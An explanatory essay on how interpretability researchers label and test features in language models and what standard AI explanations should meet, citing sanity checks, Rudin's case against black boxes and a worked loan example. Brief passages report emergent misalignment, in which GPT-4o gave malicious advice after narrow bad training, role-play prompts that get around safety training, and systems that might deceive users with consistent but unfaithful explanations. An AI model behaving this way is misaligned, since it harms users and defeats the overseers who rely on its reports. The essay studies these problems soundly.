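Most users can't check how an AI system reached its answer, but researchers who have a copy of the model can look inside it and run experiments. Their field is called mechanistic interpretability, and its explanations can have the same problems as explanations in other sciences.

### How researchers label a feature

A language model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers first looked for meaning in single positions in the list, called neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers now use a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few patterns, called features:

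activations ≈ (z₁ × d₁) + (z₂ × d₂) + (z₃ × d₃) + …

Each d is a fixed list of numbers that defines one feature, and each z is how active that feature is for a given word. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the activations accurately and penalises it for using many features at once, so nearly all the z's are zero for any one word. There can be millions of features, and training doesn't label them with meanings.

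Researchers usually get from there to a claim such as "this feature represents fruit" in four steps:

1. They run a large collection of text through the model and find the passages that activate the feature most.
2. They read these passages, or have a language model read them, and write a short label.
3. They use the label to predict which other passages will activate the feature.
4. They change how active the feature is, which is called steering, and see whether the model's output changes as the label suggests.

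Nobody could label millions of features by hand, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built software that uses language models to write and score the labels, which they present in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. A label describes what a feature responds to or does, but not how the model computes it, so it is closer to a functional explanation than a mechanistic one.

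The third step can catch labels that are too broad or too narrow, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes a test for each. Suppose a feature responds to every kind of fruit. If a language model is asked to write passages that fit the label "food", it will sometimes write about bread, which won't activate the feature. The label "apples" passes that test but fails the second one, where the label is used to pick out all the passages that activate the feature, because it misses the ones about bananas.

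For the fourth step, *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives a judge three sets of texts. The model wrote one set while researchers amplified the feature, and the other two while they amplified random features. The judge has to pick the set that matches the label, and a guess would be right a third of the time. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, calls tests of a feature's effect on the output the most rigorous kind. The third step can't replace these tests, because the text that activates a feature may be a poor guide to what the feature makes the model write. *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore looks for a label that covers both the activating text and the effect on the output.

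### A neuron with three meanings

A researcher who stops after the second step can easily be misled, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They picked neurons at random in BERT, an early language model, and read the ten sentences that activated each one most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of online questions were questions about what songs meant. The top sentences from a collection of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of pockets and bags.

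The researchers then had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences had activated anything.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| The top sentences for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| The top sentences for a random mixture of neurons | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Sentences picked at random | 4 of 29 (14%) |

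Random mixtures of neurons seemed just as meaningful as real neurons, so a clear pattern in the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly is very weak evidence that the neuron represents that pattern. The patterns also changed with the collection of sentences used, and each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection also covers only a narrow part of English. Finally, some people see patterns very readily. One annotator found 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another found 23 patterns in 40 sets. But some patterns were real. In all four collections, some words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose, and this happened far more often than chance would produce.

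Researchers now have better ways to write labels. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples documents from the whole range of activation, including documents that don't activate the feature. A language model writes a label from 10 documents, then uses it to predict how strongly each of 50 documents activates the feature. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have AI agents propose competing labels and test them against each other, which gives better labels than stopping at the first one. These methods fix the problem of looking only at extreme cases, but they fix the problem of narrow collections only if the text is varied, so the advice from 2021 to test every label on several collections still holds.

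### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Some methods produce convincing explanations even for networks that have learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods meant to highlight the parts of a picture that influenced an image classifier. They replaced what the network had learned with random numbers, one layer at a time, and reapplied each method. If the highlights stay the same, they can't depend on anything the network learned.

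Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave almost the same highlights for trained and randomised networks. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Some other methods had mixed results. With integrated gradients, for instance, people could still make out the shape of a bird after several layers were randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative scores had completely changed.

A simple program that finds edges in pictures, without using the network, produced images very similar to those from some of these methods. The outline of a bird seems like a good explanation for the answer "bird" because the viewer would also have looked at the bird.

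The test can be too harsh. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task and the pictures. When the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the right answer, Guided Backpropagation passed. Failing the original test is a good reason not to rely on a method to find faults in that kind of network, but the method may still be useful elsewhere. Some researchers now run the test as a routine check on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

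The same problem has since appeared in language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on models of several sizes and on randomised copies of them. A language model labelled each feature the autoencoders found, then used the label to judge whether marked words in a passage activate that feature. In many cases, particularly with larger models, its judgements were about as accurate for the randomised copies as for the trained models.

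The labels for the random copies could still be correct, because many features in a random network respond to a single word, which is easy to describe. But such a label describes only the text. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models but not in the random copies, and the usual scores don't measure this difference.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. The labels still scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test that involved editing the model's activity, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. The researchers also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in real models, three of the four kinds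 of autoencoder found only 7–9% of the features, though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations quite well without finding the features that make them up.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested thousands of places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. If a test gives a false positive one time in twenty, running it on 10,000 places where there is nothing to find will produce about 500 false positives. The paper recommends running every analysis on a randomised network too, and reporting a finding only if the real network gives a clearly different result. This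 takes little work, and brain scientists can't do anything equivalent.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Altering part of a system is better than only observing it, but it can also mislead. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the chip used in early Apple and Atari computers. Engineers already knew exactly how the chip worked, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods would reveal this. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

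"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed each transistor in turn from a simulated chip running three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped only one or two. A neuroscientist might call a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong "the Donkey Kong transistor". That label would be wrong, even though the experiment was sound and the game did need that transistor, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that happen to matter for some games and not others.

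The other methods did little better. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last dot shown on the screen, although their function was not directly related to brightness. A method for inferring how parts of the chip influence each other identified some connections correctly but missed others.

A good explanation of the chip is fairly short. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two stored numbers, for example) and saves the result. This explanation leaves out nearly everything about individual transistors, yet it explains more than the complete wiring diagram. The neuroscience methods failed to find the right level of description, and more data wouldn't have helped.

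Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had repeated a single operation. Researchers can make a language model do this by giving it only sums, which is how they found the parallel pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition.

Researchers disagree about how often experiments like these mislead them in language models. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that altering a model's activity can switch on a pathway the model doesn't normally use, creating an illusion in which the output changes as predicted but for the wrong reason. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues answer that this definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations everyone accepts, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov's group trained and tested its methods. Experiments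 can also make an important part of a model seem unimportant, because a spare pathway may take over when researchers remove the one the model was using.

### Labels that led somewhere

A rough label, like a mechanic's rough guess, helps only if someone goes on to check it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives a well-tested example from OpenAI. It examines why a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. For instance, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

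The researchers compared the model's features before and after this training. Out of 2.1 million, they chose the 1,000 whose activity had risen the most, amplified each one in the original model, and kept the ten that most strongly produced malicious answers. They waited until they had chosen these ten before reading the texts that activated them. The one with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature.

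Amplifying this feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the badly trained models give fewer. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model the researchers examined from every aligned one. It gave an early warning too, because the activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the models still scored zero on the test for malicious answers.

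This is strong evidence that the feature matters, but weaker evidence for its label. The researchers steered the feature before they labelled it, so the steering didn't test a prediction made from the label. Other evidence fits the label. The feature responds strongly to prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by asking it to play a character, and the phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the reasoning traces of some models that OpenAI had rewarded for bad answers. But the feature is only part of the explanation. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, and amplifying the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions without producing more factual mistakes. Wang and colleagues say this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for.

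In another case, researchers had the descriptions before they found the cause. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Anthropic reports that its method for turning internal activity into sentences helped researchers find the training data that caused this. Such descriptions can be false, but here they only had to suggest where to look. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* adds a more systematic test, in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than the comparison agents.

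### A label that failed

Several research groups had labelled some features as representing reasoning because they were much more active on worked solutions than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this label on six models. They selected the 100 most promising features in each of 22 set-ups and found the words that activated each feature most. Then they inserted a few of these words into ordinary text that contained no reasoning. This alone raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the set-up.

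They used a language model to propose what each of 248 of the remaining features really responded to, and to generate counterexamples to the reasoning label. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and reworded real reasoning so that the feature hardly responded. It produced such counterexamples for all 248 features. Many of them responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out". In a small further experiment, amplifying three of the supposed reasoning features never improved the studied model's test scores and sometimes made them much worse.

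The original label was a reasonable guess, since people often write such phrases when they are reasoning. The mistake was to treat a difference between two kinds of text as proof. However, the test was strict, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find exceptions. A search that long might find exceptions to many labels that researchers accept, and running it on some of those labels would show how much a failure counts against a label. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning could be spread across many features, in which case no single feature would pass.

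### Whether anyone can fully understand a model

Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for a complete account of how a model works. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that the interpretability team at Google DeepMind had dropped this aim to work on particular safety problems and measure progress on practical tasks. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarises the hope as detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time. That would still miss about one in five concepts, which other methods would have to catch.

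*An ambitious vision for interpretability* defends the original aim. It argues that researchers are finding simpler and simpler accounts of how parts of a network work together, and that these accounts are most valuable when competing hypotheses are otherwise hard to tell apart. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that judging the field by practical tasks will gradually push out the work that produces understanding, because only methods that beat simpler alternatives on those tasks will survive.

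There may also be no single correct explanation to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers who searched small networks exhaustively found many incompatible explanations that fitted the same behaviour. Several pathways producing the same behaviour wouldn't be a serious problem on their own, because a full explanation could list them all. It is harder to know what to do when two explanations conflict and no experiment so far can decide between them.

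For large models, the evidence currently favours Nanda's view. The usual scores often don't distinguish a trained network from a random one, so researchers are a long way from a complete account. People can fully understand the chip partly because engineers designed it in separate parts with separate jobs, and nobody designed a language model that way. But the evidence could change as AI agents take over proposing and testing labels. Whether partial understanding is enough also depends on its purpose, as Motz and colleagues argue about understanding in general. It was enough to trace the wrong-language answers to their cause, but it would not be enough to guarantee that a model has no harmful tendencies, because the part that nobody understands might contain one.

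### Slogans as folk theories

Most people who explain language models never look inside one and instead rely on slogans such as "it's just autocomplete". Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, calls these folk theories, informal, often unspoken explanations that guide how people use a technology. Experts hold them too. Each one starts from something true but treats it as an explanation of the whole system.

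| Folk theory | What is true | The mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Models first learn by predicting the next word | Ignoring what later training and tools add |
| It gives the average of the internet | Models learn how likely each continuation is | Thinking bland writing is unavoidable, when prompts and settings affect it |
| It only repeats its training data | Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Treating all output as copied |
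| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The model itself stays fixed, but a product may store chats separately | Trusting or dismissing its memory without checking the product |
| Safety training is a removable filter | Safety training changes the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge | Assuming that removing it would change nothing else |
| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | Models can do many tasks without having a human-like mind | Taking fluent writing as proof of beliefs, or dismissing real abilities |

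Some of these slogans began as more careful claims. "Stochastic parrots", for example, came from a broad criticism of the size of models, the sources of their training data and the harm their text could do. Lin responds to "just autocomplete" by citing a system that answers questions about genetics. The system was still predicting the next word, but it scored 0.83 on a benchmark when it could search scientific databases, while models without such tools scored at most 0.44.

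Lin's examples from publishers' policies are less convincing. One policy warns that language models can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin thinks this encourages people to see the models as mere text generators, but the warning is true. The paper also doesn't measure how often slogans cause bad decisions, although it cites studies in which users confused generating an answer with searching for one.

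Researchers' own metaphors carry similar risks. Li and colleagues note that a metaphor brings related ideas with it, as when calling love a war makes a partner seem like an opponent. Comparing a model to a brain is useful if it only means that the model's internal parts have functions researchers can look for, but it goes too far if it suggests that the model also has emotions or bodily needs. Li and colleagues prefer to say that models build their own kind of understanding from text. But they base this on a theory of how people understand the world through their bodies, so it is also a metaphor and needs the same care.

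A slogan can still suggest good hypotheses. Someone who thinks of a model as autocomplete might predict that it will do worse on an unusual version of a familiar puzzle, which is easy to test. But the slogan gives no reason to expect that replacing a model's internal activity for "Texas" with its activity for "California" would change its answer from Austin to Sacramento.

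## What standard an explanation of an AI system should meet

Researchers and philosophers disagree about how good an AI system's explanation has to be. When a program refuses someone a loan, some would accept an explanation as good as a loan officer's. Others want a better one, or a program so simple that it needs no separate explanation, or a chance to question the program at length.

### The human standard

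Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people hold AI systems to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A lender may warm to a well-dressed applicant within seconds and later cite the applicant's income as the reason for approving the loan. A trial judge may disbelieve a witness because of how the witness behaves in court, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn such findings. The experiments on stockings and swapped photographs support this view.

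Zerilli and colleagues want AI systems to give the kind of reasons that people give to justify their actions. If Mary stays home on a Saturday night because she is saving for a house, that reason explains her choice better than a description of her billions of neurons would. A driver who pays a high insurance premium probably wants to know how much their age and night driving affected the price, or whether they would have paid less if they had driven less at night. An insurer can work this out by testing its program on different inputs, without describing the program's internal calculations.

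Demanding fuller explanations can lead to worse decisions. In 2018, a House of Lords committee said that a system with a substantial effect on people's lives should be able to explain its decisions fully, even if this meant delaying the use of some neural networks. If a delayed system would have been more accurate than the people it was meant to replace, those affected would get less accurate decisions from people who can't fully explain them either.

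The British Psychological Society describes research by Bonezzi and colleagues suggesting that people demand more from algorithms than from humans because they wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions.

The argument somewhat overstates how badly people explain themselves. Morris and colleagues found that people could report quite accurately how much weight they gave to the features of a home. Zerilli and colleagues would vary the standard with the stakes, scrutinising high-stakes decisions more closely whether a person or an AI makes them. They also think a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less biased than people.

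### A stricter standard for machines

One reason to demand more from AI is that a single program can repeat the same mistake many times. Loan officers make different mistakes, so an applicant who meets an unfair one can try another, but if every bank buys the same program, the applicant may meet the same mistake everywhere. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court's ruling also affects a whole country, and that the standard should depend on how much is at stake. This is a fair reply, but by that standard a program that decides a million applications would still need a better explanation than any one loan officer would.

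Engineers can also inspect and change a program in ways that nobody can inspect and change a brain. In 2018, a Boeing 737 Max crashed and killed 189 people after its software pushed the nose down. The software did this because a sensor reading showed that the nose was too high. That explanation is true, but it leaves out that the sensor had failed and that the design was at fault for relying on only one. Engineers needed to know this to make the aircraft safer.

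Large neural networks are much harder to inspect, and most people could do little with the results. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) raises the question of what a non-expert could usefully do with a pattern of neural activity. It is therefore reasonable to demand that developers and auditors be able to inspect a system, but inspection won't show a refused applicant what to do next.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI systems explain themselves as well as people do, but thinks the parts they leave unexplained are more dangerous. People's hidden mental processes vary little from person to person and have changed slowly, so we know roughly how people go wrong. AI systems differ from one another, change quickly and learn from very different data. A prejudiced loan officer will probably discriminate in familiar ways, while a program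 might discriminate in a new way that nobody thinks to look for. If the program gave plausible reasons for its decisions, the discrimination could be even harder to notice.

Hill's argument gets weaker as people gain experience with a particular system. Hill allows that there might be no relevant difference if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed as slowly as people do, and we had watched it for a long time. Similarly, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) think a system needs no explanation if its mistakes don't matter much, or if people have studied the problem well and tested the system thoroughly in real use. Their examples include programs that sort post and systems that prevent aircraft collisions.

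### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use models that people can understand directly when the stakes are high. The usual alternative is to build a complicated model and explain it with a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the simpler model always agreed with the complicated one, the complicated one would be unnecessary. If they agree in only 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and a defendant or patient can't tell which cases those are.

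Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information, and its owner keeps the formula secret. On data from Broward County in Florida, the following rules were about as accurate:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
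3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm found these rules by looking for the list with the lowest value of

share of cases the rules get wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of adding a rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the share of errors by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computing problem, but this one took less than a minute.

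Short rules also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Anyone can also see what short rules leave out. By contrast, Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is.

Rudin argues that simpler models need not be less accurate, as many people assume, when the data come as a table of meaningful facts such as age and income. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers told entrants to build a complicated model and then explain it, but a model that people could read directly did just as well and won a prize. Rudin suggests that this happens because many different models usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

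Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are, which would force them to try those methods.

Rudin's case is strong for loans and bail, but harder to extend to other uses of AI. Rudin describes networks that identify a bird in a photograph by comparing its head or feathers with those in training pictures. These comparisons determine the answer, and the networks are roughly as accurate as ordinary ones. But no short list of rules can answer open-ended questions in fluent English. Applying Rudin's standard to language models would mean keeping them out of high-stakes decisions or finding some other way to make them interpretable.

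### Explanations that survive questioning

In 2024, Myers and Chater proposed an approach they call interactive explainability. Like Zerilli and colleagues, they start from the facts that people can't inspect one another's brains and often misreport why they did something. But they think people manage because they test each other's reasons instead of just accepting them. In an article for Warwick Business School, they recommend doing the same with AI systems. A user can ask what the system would say if an assumption changed, ask it to justify its answers, check whether its answers to related questions are consistent, and challenge it when it contradicts itself.

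*Talking Back* (2025) gives an example of why one answer is often not enough. An employer might say they chose one candidate because of their PhD and many publications, and another because of their industrial experience and large grants. Each reason is sensible alone, but together they don't show which candidate the employer would choose if both applied for the same job. A second question could reveal this.

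An obvious weakness of this approach is that a fluent system may give answers that are consistent with each other but not with its decisions. Chater and Myers acknowledge in their article for Warwick Business School that a system could pass every check and still be unreliable, or even be trying to deceive its users. They also think studying a system's internal workings remains important for safety.

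Questioners can partly fix this problem by checking the answers against what the system does. If a lender's chatbot claims that a longer credit history would have led to approval, staff can change that entry and run the application again. Nobody can rerun a hiring committee's decision with one detail changed, so questioning is potentially more powerful with AI systems than with people, provided the questioner has access to the system and enough time.

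It is less clear how much ordinary users gain from asking questions. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, a review of 48 user studies, calls the evidence on the benefits of interactive explanations unclear. Courts leave cross-examination to trained lawyers, but a refused applicant may not know what to ask.

### Why people accept each other's reasons

People accept reasons from each other that are often inaccurate. Whether they should accept equally inaccurate reasons from AI systems depends on why they accept them from people.

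Giving a reason may also work as a promise. If a loan officer refuses someone because of a short credit history, colleagues expect the officer to treat similar applicants the same way, and can object if that doesn't happen. The reason may therefore be a good guide to future decisions even if it was a poor account of the first one. In some later experiments on choice blindness, which fit this idea, people who had defended a face they hadn't chosen tended to choose that face when they saw the same pair again.

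When one program explains another's decisions, the explanation is not a promise about future decisions, because it has no effect on how the other program handles the next applicant. A language model's explanation can affect what the model writes later in the same conversation, but usually not what it writes to the next customer.

People also share a background, so a listener can fill in much of what a loan officer leaves out. Both know what it is like to assess a stranger. Bonezzi's research suggests that this shared background can mislead listeners, but it gives them a rough idea of which mistakes to expect.

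Inaccurate human reasons can therefore still be useful, because other things make up for the inaccuracy. A bank can provide some of these for its program, for instance by making a member of staff answer for the program's decisions and correct them. If it doesn't, the explanation itself has to be more accurate than a person's would need to be. Zerilli and colleagues object that machines don't need the threat of punishment, since they have no selfish motives to restrain. But accountability also pushes people to find and correct honest mistakes, which somebody has to do for a program too.

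Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation can be good enough because it is useful, even if it isn't faithful. Zerilli and colleagues accept explanations that use a simplified model of the original one. Rudin shows how these can go wrong. In US crime data, race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a second model could use race to imitate a program's predictions quite well, even if the program never used it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it built its own model of COMPAS, found that race mattered in that model, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Such a model might help a journalist predict the program's scores, but it would mislead a defendant who wanted to challenge one.

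### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017, researchers had no agreed way to test explanations, and many relied on their own sense of what was easy to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the possible tests into three levels.

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example for a loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The people who would really use the explanation | The real task, or part of it | Loan officers look for mistakes in real applications |
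| Human-grounded | Ordinary people | A simplified task | Volunteers predict the model's decisions |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Researchers calculate a stand-in for quality | Researchers count the factors in each explanation |

The first level gives the best evidence but takes the most effort. The third takes little effort, but is worth using only if earlier experiments have shown that the stand-in tracks something people need. Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to connect the levels by recording how well many methods worked on many real tasks, then looking for patterns that would predict which method suits a new task. They admitted that this would take a lot of work, since each method would need a separate experiment for each task.

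They also recommended comparing AI explanations with human ones at the first level, by measuring how much each helps other people do the task. This would make the debate about the human standard testable. For example, the bank could give one group of reviewers a loan officer's reasons and another group the program's, then see which group caught more mistakes.

Later researchers kept the distinction between real and simplified tasks but put more emphasis on purpose. In *Human-Centered Evaluation of Explanations*, Boyd-Graber, Carton and colleagues (2022) advise researchers to choose the task and recruit participants only after deciding whom an explanation is for and what it should help those people do, such as find faults in a model or check it for bias. They cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues which found that simplified tasks can be a poor guide to how well an explanation works in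 real use. Mueller and colleagues recommend measuring how well the person and the AI system perform together, because either can do well alone while the combination does badly.

The level of evaluation that involves no human participants has changed the most. Researchers now often give the prediction task, which Doshi-Velez and Kim designed for people, to a second language model. None of the original levels directly required an explanation to be faithful, but researchers have since added tests of faithfulness, such as those that use randomised networks and altered inputs.

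### One loan explanation, four jobs

In an invented example, a bank's model rejects 50 applicants, and a separate program gives each of them the same explanation, "short credit history". Staff rerun every application with a longer credit history and everything else unchanged.

- For 20 people, the model now approves the loan, so the explanation was right.
- For another 20, it approves the loan only if they also have less debt, so the explanation was true but incomplete.
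- For the last 10, a longer history makes no difference, but a different postcode leads to approval. The explanation was false.

The bank then tests the explanation for four jobs.

| Job | What the bank counts | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping applicants act | Refused applicants who pick a change that would get them approved | 8 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Predicting other decisions | Correct predictions about new applications | 60 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
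| Catching errors | Refusals caused by postcode that reviewers question | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Suggesting what the model has learned | Experiments an analyst needs to find how long a history the model requires | 11 | 4 |

The explanation helps more people than guessing would, but the other 30 could wait years for a longer history and still be refused. To help applicants act, an explanation has to be right about what would change the decision, though it needn't describe how the model calculates anything. "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" would be more useful to an applicant for whom it was true. Rudin points out that the smallest change needed may differ between applicants, so the bank would have to work it out for each one.

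Reviewers are worse at catching errors with the explanation because a short credit history sounds like a sensible reason to refuse a loan, so they don't look any further. Only a faithful explanation would have told them about the postcode. Asking the reviewers whether the explanation was helpful wouldn't reveal the problem. Comparing it with a loan officer's explanation wouldn't either, because the officer might have given the same reason.

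**Suggesting what the model has learned.** The explanation gives an analyst a hypothesis to test. The analyst changes the length of the credit history a few months at a time and finds that the model treats anything under two years as a risk. The explanation can be useful here even though it is sometimes false, because the analyst checks it. These tests show only how the model behaves. Finding out whether people with short histories really fail to repay more often would require data about borrowers.

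**Predicting other decisions.** The explanation seems to help here, since correct predictions rise from 60 to 76 out of 100. But the bank deliberately included 20 applications for which the explanation is misleading. Some came from newcomers with short histories whom the model approves because of their large savings. Others came from people with long histories whom it refuses because of their postcodes.

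| Applications | Correct without the explanation | Correct with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 where credit history points to the right prediction | 48 (60%) | 72 (90%) |
| 20 where it points to the wrong one | 12 (60%) | 4 (20%) |
| All 100 | 60 (60%) | 76 (76%) |

The explanation raises accuracy by 30 percentage points on the ordinary applications and lowers it by 40 on the misleading ones. If m is the share of misleading applications in the test, the overall change in percentage points is

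30 × (1 − m) − 40 × m = 30 − 70m

With m at 0.2, this gives the gain of 16 points. With no misleading applications, the gain would be 30 points. If misleading applications made up more than three-sevenths of the test (about 43%), the explanation would do more harm than good. The same explanation can therefore pass or fail depending on which applications the bank chooses for the test.

A random sample of real applications would show how much the explanation helps on average. The bank should separately report results for applications where the explanation misleads readers, particularly if many of them come from one group, such as newcomers. It can find these applications before the test by searching for ones with short histories that the model approves and ones with long histories that it refuses. As a control, it should also give a third group of readers explanations taken from other applications.
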